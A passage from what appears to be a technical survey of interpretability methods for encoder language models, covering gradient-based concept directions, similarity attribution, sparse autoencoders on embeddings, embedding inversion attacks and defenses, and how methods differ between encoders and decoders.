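The second number in the gradient for the correct pronoun is negative for Alice and positive for Bob, so $h$ can be close to 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. With $W_d = (0, -1)$ and $b_d = (-1, 0)$, the decoder reproduces both differences. Subtracting a small multiple of Alice's difference from the weights raises $w$ and $b$ equally, and the model starts to prefer "she" after female names. GRADIEND would therefore pass both the encoder test and the editing test on a model that did not use names before the edit.

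The example also suggests why the balanced version of BERT-base came from a setting with $h = 0$ and a positive $\alpha$. That edit adds only a multiple of $b_d$, which lowers $w$, the link between name and pronoun. The strongly biased versions used nonzero values of $h$, so their edits also included $W_d$, which changes $b$, the general preference for one pronoun.

Gradients avoid one weakness of probes, because the gradient is zero for any part of a hidden state that the later layers ignore. But a non-zero gradient only means changing a weight would affect the output. The weight may not have carried any information about gender before the change.

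The best answer to the objection is that the edits transferred to other words. An edit learned from pronouns also changed the models' predictions of first names and their answers to prompts of the form "Is Alice a 'woman' or a 'man'? Alice is a '[MASK]'". BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa moved in the intended direction, but DistilBERT's male version ended up on the female side. This transfer would be unlikely unless the original models already linked these words in some way. The link may be only that words for women have similar vectors at the output, so the transfer does not show that the models use one gender feature to interpret a text. In RoBERTa, the edit transferred to other words even though $h$ responded only to the pronouns, so the encoder and the decoder need separate tests.

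Two useful controls would be to train the same network on a BERT with random weights and to use an arbitrary pair of words, such as "table" and "river", much as control tasks give words random labels. If these controls produced equally high correlations and equally broad effects, the results for gender would be far less informative.

*The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) extends the method but does not include such controls. In one experiment, Drechsel and Herbold train on some positive and negative adjectives and test on others. The two sentiments separated clearly for the training words and less clearly for the few held-out ones. Another experiment compares 45 pairs of classes in multilingual BERT by giving each trained encoder examples from the other classes. The encoders placed words for Muslims closer to "Asian", "Black" and negative sentiment, and further from "White".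 Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that this comparison has no null controls and treat such patterns as hypotheses. The patterns varied little across three training runs, but this consistency does not rule out a systematic error in the method.

### Rules or memorised contexts in German

German articles allow a test of what the edits affect beyond their target, because the same word serves several grammatical functions:

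| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tests whether models choose articles by grammatical rules or by memorised associations between words and contexts. It trains a separate GRADIEND network for each of many changes of gender or case, such as from feminine genitive "der" to feminine accusative "die". This edit should not affect masculine nouns if the model follows abstract rules, but it should affect "der" everywhere if the model relies on the surface word.

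The networks received the gradient for the wrong article, because the models often gave the right one such a high probability that its gradient was close to zero. Training also included sentences from all the other combinations of gender and case, for which the target was no change. In two German BERT models, the correlation between $h$ and the labels was above 0.9 for every change. It was 0.81 to 0.95 in ModernGBERT, a German encoder with a billion parameters, and 0.50 to 0.73 in a multilingual encoder and two decoders. For the decoders, Drechsel and colleagues had to add a classifier that also uses the words after the gap.

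The edits were kept small enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's language score on neutral text. In GermanBERT, the edit from feminine genitive "der" to accusative "die" raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the genitive, 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points for masculine subjects, although "die" is wrong in all three contexts. On text without articles, the increase was 0.18 points. Across all the edits, some effects followed grammatical categories and others followed the surface word.

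Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each decoder changed most. Among edits that swap the same two articles, the largest overlap between any two was 75% to 90%, averaged over the six models. In a control group of edits that swap different pairs of articles, it was 39%. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations rather than purely on rules.

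The spillover is real, but memorisation is not the only explanation. A model could determine gender and case by rule and then use the same weights to produce "der" in all three functions. An edit to those shared weights would spill over in the same way, and edits for the same two articles would overlap. The training examples with no change teach the network to give $h$ a value near zero for other combinations, but they do not prevent spillover because the finished edit adds the same direction to the weights for every sentence. Giving the models invented nouns whose gender is clear from the context would be a better test of memorisation.

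### Computing a direction from the model's own weights

Observable propagation, which Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) developed on decoders, needs almost no examples. It begins with an observable, a weighted sum of the model's output scores. The difference $f = s_{\text{are}} - s_{\text{is}}$ is one example, and "she" minus "he" is another. If $n$ is a vector with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other word, and a linear model computes its scores as $Wx$, then

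$$f = n^\top W x = (W^\top n)^\top x$$

The vector $W^\top n$ is the direction in the input that determines $f$. Suppose the score for "she" is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the score for "he" is $-x_1 + x_2$. The direction is then (3, 0), because $x_2$ raises both scores equally and cancels out.

In a transformer, the calculation runs backwards from the output through a chosen series of components. For an attention head, it treats the attention weights as constants and multiplies by the head's value and output matrices. For a feed-forward block, it uses the gradient at a typical input. If $W_U$ turns the last hidden state into scores, the direction for a single head, ignoring the rescaling steps, is

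$$v = (W_U W_O W_V)^\top n$$

and token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}\, v \cdot h_j$ to the score difference through that head, where $h_j$ is again a hidden state. Rescaling barely affected the directions that Dunefsky and Cohan checked, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the results with and without it.

They applied the method to GPT-Neo, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters. One observable was "she" minus "he", and another compared "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" with "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". The directions for the two observables had a cosine similarity of 0.966 along paths through the same early heads. The projection of a name's hidden state onto the occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference between the two groups of jobs on 600 prompts with names. In ordinary text, the tokens with the highest values were mostly female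 names. GPT-Neo therefore seems to use much the same information about a name to predict pronouns and occupations.

Dunefsky and Cohan also compared the method with directions learned from labelled examples. Linear regression needed 60 prompts to match it on pronouns, and logistic regression needed 50 snippets to match it on telling C code from Python. The method's main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer labels.

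The direction comes from the model's own matrices, so the objection to GRADIEND applies less to this method. But the method ignores how the model computes its attention weights. One head had the longest direction vector for "she" minus "he", yet in path patching it had little effect on the output. The head could have passed on gender information, but apparently did not in these sentences.

The calculation doesn't require a decoder, so in BERT a researcher could start from $f$ at [MASK] and work back to the hidden state of "keys". The many indirect routes between the two would make this difficult, because each has its own direction.

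### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

Gradients can also help find features without supervision. A standard sparse autoencoder treats two reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad. But *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2, the effect of changing the hidden state could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the direction of the change. A latent with a small activation may therefore strongly affect the output, but a TopK autoencoder is likely to drop it.

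Their gradient-aware version keeps the $k$ latents with the highest values of

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i \left| d_i \cdot \nabla_h L \right|$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the hidden state. The product estimates how much the loss would change without the latent. Suppose one latent has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1 along its direction, while another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2. Their estimated effects are 0.3 and 2. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ keeps the first latent, while the gradient-aware version, with $\beta$ set to 100,000, keeps the second.

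On layer 7 of GPT-2, with 32 active latents per token, 34% of latents were practically never active, compared with 43% for ordinary TopK. Reconstruction error was about the same, and GPT-2 predicted text slightly better from the reconstructed states. On average, adding a latent's direction to the hidden state raised the probability of the words it points to more than five times as much as it did with TopK.

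The better prediction may arise because the loss depends on the actual next word, so the choice of latents uses information that GPT-2 does not have at that point. Which latents are active therefore no longer depends on the hidden state alone. On an encoder, the method would need masked words or task labels to compute a loss. The steering result is more convincing because it shows how a latent's direction affects the output in new contexts. Olmo and colleagues did not test whether other seeds would yield the same latents.

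### Targeted and unsupervised search compared

The methods differ in what the researcher has to supply and in what counts as a test of the result.

| Method | Labels needed | What it finds | Where it lives | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND | Sentences with a correct word and a chosen alternative | One direction for the chosen contrast | Weights | Edit the model and test words absent from training; repeat on a random model |
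| Observable propagation | Two or more output words, almost no text | One direction for each path through the model | Hidden states | Compare with the model's scores on new text; patch the components on the path |
| Gradient-aware SAE | None, but the loss requires the correct words | Thousands of latents, chosen partly for their effect | Hidden states | Interpret the latents, add their directions during a run, and retrain from another seed |
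| Standard SAE | None | Thousands of latents that reconstruct the hidden state | Hidden states | The same tests, with more attention to whether the model uses the latents |

A targeted search answers a precise question with little effort, but it always returns a direction for the contrast it was given and cannot reveal a property nobody thought to look for. An unsupervised search can reveal such properties, but it requires interpreting many latents, and the relevant property may be missing or split among several of them.

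In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared GRADIEND with five other targeted methods and with existing SAEs on 15 tasks and ten decoder language models. The targeted methods used hidden states, gradients with respect to hidden states, or gradients with respect to weights. Each method either trained an encoder and decoder on these inputs or averaged the differences between the correct word and the alternative, reversing the sign for one class.

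Averages of hidden states were best at detecting a property, while gradients with respect to weights were best at changing the model's behaviour. A plain average of these gradients usually did at least as well as GRADIEND's trained network. The two-weight example shows why an average can be enough. Reversing Bob's difference gives (1, −1), and averaging it with Alice's (−1, −1) gives (0, −1), which is $W_d$.

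This advantage also appears without weight edits. When added during the run, averaged gradients with respect to hidden states changed the output about twice as much as averaged hidden states did, provided the researchers could choose the best layer. The SAEs had the weakest effect, about 5 percentage points on average. But Drechsel and Herbold had selected one latent for each property by how well it detected the property, which may be a poor way to find latents that change the output.

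The comparison also favours gradients because it measures an intervention by the probability of the target word, and the gradient methods learned their directions from the loss on that same word. A fairer test would apply each direction and measure its effect on words or tasks not used to learn it, as the first GRADIEND study did with names. The comparison would also have to be repeated on encoders.

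## Explaining a single vector for a whole text

Many encoders are used only to turn each text into one pooled vector, also called an embedding. A search engine computes these vectors for all its documents in advance, computes another for each query, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The similarity is usually the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1.

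The output to explain is a similarity score for a pair of texts rather than a class label, and a word's contribution to it depends on the other text. "Coffee" in a query raises the similarity to a document about cafés but not to one about tax law. In the simplest case, the score is $xy$, where $x$ is a number from one text and $y$ a number from the other. If both start at 0, raising only one of them to 1 leaves the score at 0, while raising both gives 1. The increase comes from the two together, so an attribution with one score per word cannot describe it.

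### Splitting a similarity score into pairs of words

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extended integrated gradients to pairs of texts. A Siamese encoder processes both texts with the same weights. The score for the pair is $f(a, b) = e(a) \cdot e(b)$, where $e(a)$ is the pooled vector of text $a$.

The derivation first applies integrated gradients to each number in the pooled vector separately. With a baseline input $a'$, completeness gives, for number $k$,

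$$e_k(a) - e_k(a') = \sum_i (J_a)_{ki}\,(a_i - a'_i), \qquad (J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

The matrix $J_a$, the integrated Jacobian, has a row for each number in the pooled vector and a column for each input number. The same equation holds for text $b$. If the pooled vectors of both baselines are zero, multiplying the two equations and adding over $k$ gives

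$$f(a, b) = \sum_i \sum_j (a_i - a'_i)\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b_j - b'_j)$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each text. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table whose entries sum to the similarity score.

Take the texts "bad coffee" and "coffee not good", and suppose the pooled vector has only two numbers. In the first text, "bad" contributes (0, 2) and "coffee" (3, 0). In the second, "coffee" contributes (3, 0), "not" (0, 3) and "good" (0, −1). Both pooled vectors are then (3, 2), and the table contains the dot products of the contributions:

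| | coffee | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **bad** | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| **coffee** | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The entries add up to 13, which is also the dot product of (3, 2) with itself. Möller and colleagues found that, in a real example with a score of 0.82, the model linked "not" and "good" to "bad" and matched "coffee" with "coffee".

Ordinary encoders give the baseline a nonzero vector. Möller and colleagues used a row of padding tokens as the baseline and subtracted its vector from every embedding. They also replaced the cosine with the dot product, because a zero vector cannot be scaled to length 1. These changes alter the scores, so the model needs further fine-tuning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the correct ratings, compared with 0.876 for the unadjusted version. A follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf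 Siamese Transformers* (2024), offers approximate tables for unmodified models.

Möller and colleagues call their attributions provably correct, but the proof covers only their sum. As with ordinary integrated gradients, a different baseline or path could divide the same score differently. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) more cautiously recommend treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. BiLRP, an alternative, builds the two matrices with relevance propagation instead of integrated gradients. Both methods need a backward pass for every number in each embedding, or 1,536 passes for two vectors of 768 numbers. Integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at every point on the path.

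The method can also start from the hidden states of a later layer, which is often the only practical choice. The best model was based on MPNet, a twelve-layer encoder. With 50 points on the path, the table for layer 9 differed from the score by only about 0.005, but the tables for the earliest layers were still inaccurate with 2,500 points. Most of the results for this model therefore concern pairs of hidden states rather than words, and by layer 9 the state of "good" may already contain information from "not".

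### Which words drive similarity

Across 1,000 pairs of test sentences, nouns and verbs were prominent among the strongest contributions. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative entries can cancel out. Möller and colleagues had to include 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 percentage points. A heat map that shows only the few strongest pairs can therefore misrepresent the score.

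The results also depend on the layer. At layer 11, 38% of the entries were negative, and in one example "poorly" lowered the similarity, as it should. At the output, 95% of the entries were positive, and the effect of "poorly" no longer appeared in the table.

Tests that vary the sentences themselves provide more direct evidence. Opitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nikolaev and Padó compared sentences with a fixed structure. Similarity depended more on shared nouns than on shared predicates or modifiers. Weller and colleagues tested search models on ranking documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance. The 2024 follow-up also found that Siamese encoders mostly ignore negation, so the coffee example, where the model handled "not good" correctly, is probably not typical.

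### Features in pooled vectors

A table of word pairs explains one score at a time. To find out what an embedding model represents across many texts, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the pooled vectors of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. The vectors came from text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI offers only through an online interface, so outsiders cannot check whether it is an encoder.

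Each latent describes a whole abstract rather than a token. Some correspond to subjects, such as the cosmic microwave background or arithmetic in transformers, and others to less concrete properties, such as criticism of a theory or humorous writing. The reconstruction left about 23% of the variation in the astronomy vectors unexplained with 16 of 3,072 latents active, and 9% with 128 of 12,288 active.

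GPT-4o labeled a latent using the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then received only the label and six other abstracts, half of which activated the latent. For each abstract, it output a confidence score from −1 to 1 that the latent was active. The median correlation between these scores and the correct answers was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning, with lower values for larger dictionaries.

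With only six abstracts, a rough label is often enough to distinguish them from random ones. One latent, labelled "Gibbs Sampling and Variants", has a correlation above 0.99, but its three strongest abstracts concern Gibbs sampling, the Gibbs algorithm and pruning with Gibbs distributions, so it may simply respond to the name "Gibbs". The companion workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports higher interpretability scores than those of SAEs trained on language model activations. But recognising the topic of an abstract is probably easier than predicting activity at a single token, so the higher scores do not establish that pooled vectors contain clearer features.

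Both papers also describe feature families, in which a parent latent covers a broad topic and its children cover narrower ones. O'Neill and colleagues built these families by linking latents that are active in the same abstracts, and 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family with reliable labels. Their procedure always makes the more frequent latent the parent, so part of the hierarchy comes from frequency alone.

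Editing a latent changes a search in a predictable way. Changing the strength of latent $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ adds $(z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$ to the query vector, where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. Suppose "black holes" has the direction (1, 0), "star formation" has (0, 1), and the query is (1, 2). A document at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with the query and ranks above a document at (2, 1), whose cosine is 0.80. Raising the strength of "black holes" from 1 to 4 turns the query into (4, 2). The cosines become 0.45 and 1.00, so the document at (2, 1) now ranks first.

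O'Neill and colleagues tested such edits on 50 queries in each field. They set one active latent to zero and raised an unrelated one. A language model then compared the top ten results before and after the edit and picked the changed topics from five options. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query in words to achieve the same change. When the new query vector had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, accuracy was about 20% higher for the SAE edits than for the rewritten queries.

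The edits evidently move the results towards the intended topic, but the test does not measure whether users would find the new results more useful. A simpler method might work just as well. Adding the embedding of the phrase "black holes" to the query vector would be a good control, because it requires no SAE.

### A search vocabulary inside dense retrievers

An encoder computes a hidden state for every token before it pools them, and these states may contain information that the pooled vector loses. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the final token states of search models without changing the models. They treated the latents as words and ranked documents with BM25, the word-matching formula. The cross-encoder that Lu and colleagues studied approximates BM25 internally, whereas *Latent Terms* applies the formula outside the model.

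Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active for any token. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $i$, its weight in the text is

$$w_j = \sqrt{\sum_i z_{ij}}$$

The latent's weight replaces the word count in BM25. If a latent for buying has an activation of 1 at "buy" and 3 at "purchase", its weight is 2, and BM25 treats it like a word that occurs twice. The SAEs learned only to reconstruct hidden states from general web text, without any queries or relevance labels.

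The table compares the models' usual scoring with Latent Terms. The BEIR figures are average NDCG@10 over 15 datasets. LIMIT is a simple word-matching test designed to expose the limits of single vectors. Its figures are the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 20 results.

| Model | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
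| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BERT without search training | – | 0.245 | – | – |

All four models are encoders. Ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419 on BEIR and 0.95 on LIMIT. Contriever and Nomic normally use one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the match scores. It gained nothing from Latent Terms on either measure, probably because its usual scoring already uses the token vectors.

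Contriever's result on LIMIT is strong evidence that its token states contain information its usual score does not use. Nomic's small gain is less meaningful because Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25 for each dataset, although they report that tuning made little difference. BM25 also gives rare latents more weight, which cosine similarity does not. An earlier method, CL-SR, trained its SAE on pooled vectors instead, and its search results were substantially worse than the original model's.

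BM25 suits these latents because their frequencies resemble those of words. The $r$-th most common word occurs roughly $1/r$ times as often as the most common one, and the latents approximately follow this pattern. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". About 10% cover close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and most of the rest cover broad topics, such as archaeology. Gemini 3 Pro assigned these categories, and the researchers agreed with all 500 labels they checked, though agreement was more likely because they reviewed its answers instead of labelling the latents independently.

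A vocabulary of latents can also avoid a problem with token vocabularies, which may have separate entries for forms such as "Token" and "token". A single latent can respond to both forms. SPLADE, an established search method, gives each text weights over the encoder's token vocabulary. It performs worse with ModernBERT than with BERT-base, and Geng and Yang (2026), in *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, attribute this to ModernBERT's separate entries for such forms.

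The low score for BERT without search training suggests that this training creates much of the useful structure. But Clavié and colleagues used only the final layer, and information is often easier to read from BERT's earlier layers. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained their best results about two-thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They converted these decoders to attend in both directions, then trained them for search with the SAEs frozen. Their results show that latents make a good search vocabulary, but not that the original decoders already contained one.

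### Recovering a text from its vector

Embedding inversion tests how much of a text survives in its pooled vector by trying to reconstruct the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, which needs to run the embedding model but not to see its weights:

1. A language model trained on pairs of vectors and texts makes a first guess from the target vector.
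2. The embedding model computes the vector of this guess.
3. A second language model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the search keeps the texts whose vectors are closest to the target.

In one example, the first guess for a sentence about a German painter had the right name but the wrong birth date and town. The fourth guess was identical to the original sentence.

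Morris and colleagues tested GTR-base, which is built from the encoder half of the encoder–decoder model T5. They recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, using 50 rounds of correction with several candidates per round. The first guess, before any correction, was never exactly right. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose architecture is not public, they recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. In clinical notes with invented patient names, they recovered 89% of full names.

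The vector has ample room for this information. A sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. Surprisingly, a model trained only to place related texts close together still preserves their exact wording.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on newer models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalisation, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions from text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed and 14.8% from GTR-base. For general instructions the rates were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%, and short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. They used at most five rounds and one candidate per round, so these rates are not comparable with the earlier 92%. Common openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have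 made recovery easier, since a language model can guess them without much information from the vector.

Later attacks require less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. ALGEN uses a few leaked vectors to learn a linear map into the attacker's own embedding space. Zero2Text has a language model propose sentences and needs no training in advance.

However, successful inversion does not show which content determines similarity. Suppose two clinical notes differ only in the patient's name and have the vectors (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05). An inversion model can use the second number to distinguish the names, but the cosine between the notes is 0.995, so the name hardly affects a search. The same happened with a real model in the painter example, where the second guess had a cosine of 0.99 with the target despite having the wrong day and town. Similarly, a vector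 could preserve the word "not" well enough for inversion even if the word barely affects the similarity score.

Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in GTR-base's vectors. Search quality fell by about 2%, while the BLEU score of Vec2Text's reconstructions, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. For a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, this noise has a length of about 0.28. At ten times that level, the noise is longer than the vector, and search stopped working too. Exact wording thus seems to depend on small differences that matter little for search. But Morris and colleagues had trained Vec2Text without noise, so it may have failed to use information that was still in the noisy vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise before reconstructing the text.

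*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tested an encoder that pools each block of four tokens separately and then adds noise. Up to ten rounds of inversion recovered almost none of the original wording. The experiment combined pooling with noise, so it does not show how much protection pooling alone provides.

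## How the methods change between encoders and decoders

Encoders and decoders have nearly the same parts, so most interpretability methods run on both. But the results can mean different things, because the two types differ in which tokens can exchange information, what training requires of each hidden state, and whether the output is text.

### How far a change can spread

A grid can show how information moves through an encoder or a decoder. Suppose it has four columns, for the tokens "The", "keys", "are" and "old". The bottom row holds their starting vectors, and each row above it holds the hidden states after one more layer. Arrows run from each state to the states in the next row that can use information from it. In an encoder, each state has arrows to all four columns. In a decoder, causal attention allows arrows only straight up or up and to the right, so "are" has arrows to "are"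 and "old" but none to "The" or "keys".

If we replace the state of "are" in "The keys are old" after layer 1, as in activation patching, the decoder's states for "are" and "old" can change from layer 2 onwards, while those for "The" and "keys" stay the same in every layer. In the encoder, all four states can change at layer 2.

Causal attention also provides a way to check patching code for errors. Given "The keys are old" and "The keys are new", a decoder computes identical states for the first three tokens. Swapping these states between the two runs must have no effect, so any effect reveals a programming error. In an encoder, the state of "keys" may already contain information about the last word, so if swapping it changes the output, the change may come from the difference between "old" and "new". Patching an encoder therefore shows where information is, but it is weaker evidence of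 which word the information came from.

An encoder also has more routes to trace than a decoder. In a three-layer model with four tokens, information can travel from the first token's starting vector to the last token's final state by 16 routes in an encoder and 10 in a decoder. With eleven tokens and twelve layers, there are about 285 billion routes in an encoder and 353,000 in a decoder. Most of these routes probably carry very little information, but a researcher cannot rule them out in advance.

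Causal attention can also reduce the computation needed for attribution. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes Progressive Inference, a method for decoders that classify texts. It applies the classifier to the state at every token, which gives a prediction for the text up to that point. If the probability of a negative review is 0.5 after "The film was" and 0.9 after "The film was dull", then "dull" receives a score of 0.4. One run provides all these predictions, whereas an encoder would need a separate run for each shortened text. The method depends on the model making sensible predictions for unfinished texts.

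Encoders and decoders also use different tokens to represent a whole text. The classification tests in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) use the first token's state in encoders and the last real token's state in decoders. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so its state contains nothing about the rest of the text. Comparing probes at the same position in both types of model would therefore be misleading.

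### The logit lens

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. It takes the hidden state after layer $l$, rescales it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$:

$$s^{(l)} = W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})$$

Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that a state consists of two scores, the first for "are" and the second for "is". If the state after layer 6 is (1, 2), the lens shows "is" ahead by 1. If the later layers add (3, 0), the final state is (4, 2), and "are" leads by 2. Applying the lens after every layer shows where the prediction changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place only in the last layer.

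In BERT, the prediction head has an extra layer. It multiplies the final state by another matrix, applies a non-linear function and rescales the result before comparing it with the vocabulary. Without this layer, the scores would be wrong even for the final state. But the head was trained only on final states, so its output for earlier ones may be unreliable even with the layer included. The non-linear function also makes it harder to split a score into contributions from separate layers. In most decoders, the scores depend linearly on the running sum apart from the rescaling, so $f$ can be written as a sum of what each component adds.

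Training causes a second difficulty. A decoder learns to predict the next token at every position, so one run gives a series of predictions for each token. BERT learns to restore the token at the same position, so its best guess at "keys" is almost always "keys", which is visible in the input. The lens is therefore informative mainly at [MASK], and following the predictions for ten words requires masking each one in turn.

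Decoders can behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The logit lens also gave some words systematically more probability than the final layer did. The tuned lens reduces these errors by learning a correction for each layer. Both lenses were designed mainly for models that rescale the input to each block, as ModernBERT does. BERT rescales the running sum itself, so its later layers do more than add to an intermediate state.

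Neither lens shows that a later layer uses the prediction it displays. If either lens shows "are" at layer 6 in BERT, a researcher still has to change the hidden state at that layer and check whether the final prediction changes.

### Steering without generated text

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during a run, usually to make a concept more prominent. The effect is easy to see in a decoder's output. For example, the model might start writing about a bride after a researcher adds a direction for weddings. The effect can also grow, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

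An encoder doesn't generate text, so the researcher has to choose an output to measure, such as the score of a masked word, the probability of a class or the ranking of search results. For the cabinet sentence, the output could be the difference in score $f$ between "are" and "is". If adding a direction for plural raises $f$ from 1 to 3, and adding a random direction of the same length raises it only to 1.2, the plural direction's effect beyond this control is 1.8. The researcher could also check whether the change damages the model by measuring its accuracy on masked words in unrelated sentences.

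Measuring word probabilities takes more preparation than reading a generated paragraph, but it can be more precise. It needs one run per sentence, involves no random choice of words, and does not require a person or another model to judge whether a text is about weddings. GRADIEND's tests used this method on seven models, including both encoders and decoders.

### [MASK] as a baseline input

The [MASK] token that encoders learn in masked training is a natural baseline input for integrated gradients and similar methods. An ordinary decoder never learns a token that stands for an unknown word, so users have to choose another baseline, such as a vector of zeros.

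This is one reason why Steerling-8B, the model presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, was built as a masked diffusion language model. It generates text by starting with [MASK] tokens and replacing them with words over several rounds. Its training hides anywhere from none to all of the tokens, so it includes fully masked text. Steerling-8B's attention works in both directions within a block of tokens but only backwards between blocks. The trained baseline therefore comes from masking and does not require full two-sided attention.

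However, masks can carry information themselves. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion models and found that a linear probe could predict from a single hidden state what fraction of the whole text was masked. The probe explained 82% to 91% of the variance after the first attention layer, but almost none at the starting vectors. When they masked more distant tokens and left the nearby words unchanged, the models' predictions became less certain. Inserting the direction for a high masking rate into a lightly masked text reproduced about 40% of this effect on average, with a range of 13% to 88%. A random direction had little effect.

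Replacing a word with [MASK] can both remove the word and signal to the model that more of the text is missing, and an attribution would combine the two effects. BERT is less likely to learn the masking rate, because its training masks about the same share of every text. Madsen and colleagues proposed varying the rate during training to make masked texts familiar to the model, which could create this side effect in an encoder.

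### Matched pairs

Most comparisons between encoders and decoders, including the concept-removal scores for BERT and Llama, involve models that also differ in size, data and training recipe. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same architecture apart from the direction of attention, and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The encoder learned to restore masked words, and the decoder learned to predict the next word.

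The encoders were better at classification, and the decoders were better at most text-generation tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Weller and colleagues also trained each model on the other's task for 50 billion more tokens, but the converted models did not catch up. In a search test, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 42.2 and the converted decoder of the same size scored 41.4.

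They also compared which pronouns the models preferred in sentences about stereotyped occupations. Both types favoured male pronouns, but the encoders chose gender-neutral ones much more often. Models trained on identical data can therefore behave differently, although the measurement may explain part of the gap, because the encoders filled in a mask while the test for decoders compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

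In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them all with two-sided attention. Masked training worked better for classifying texts and especially for answering questions about a passage. Next-word training worked as well for tagging tokens, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that tagging depends less on context from both sides, but they did not test this.

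They found that extra masked training worked better on a model first trained to predict the next word than on a model already trained with masking, given the same amount of extra training. This seems to conflict with the Ettin results, but the ratio of extra to initial training was very different. The longest extra training used about 52 billion tokens after an initial 100 billion, while Ettin used 50 billion after about 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues also suggest that next-word training has an advantage when data are limited, because every token contributes to the loss.

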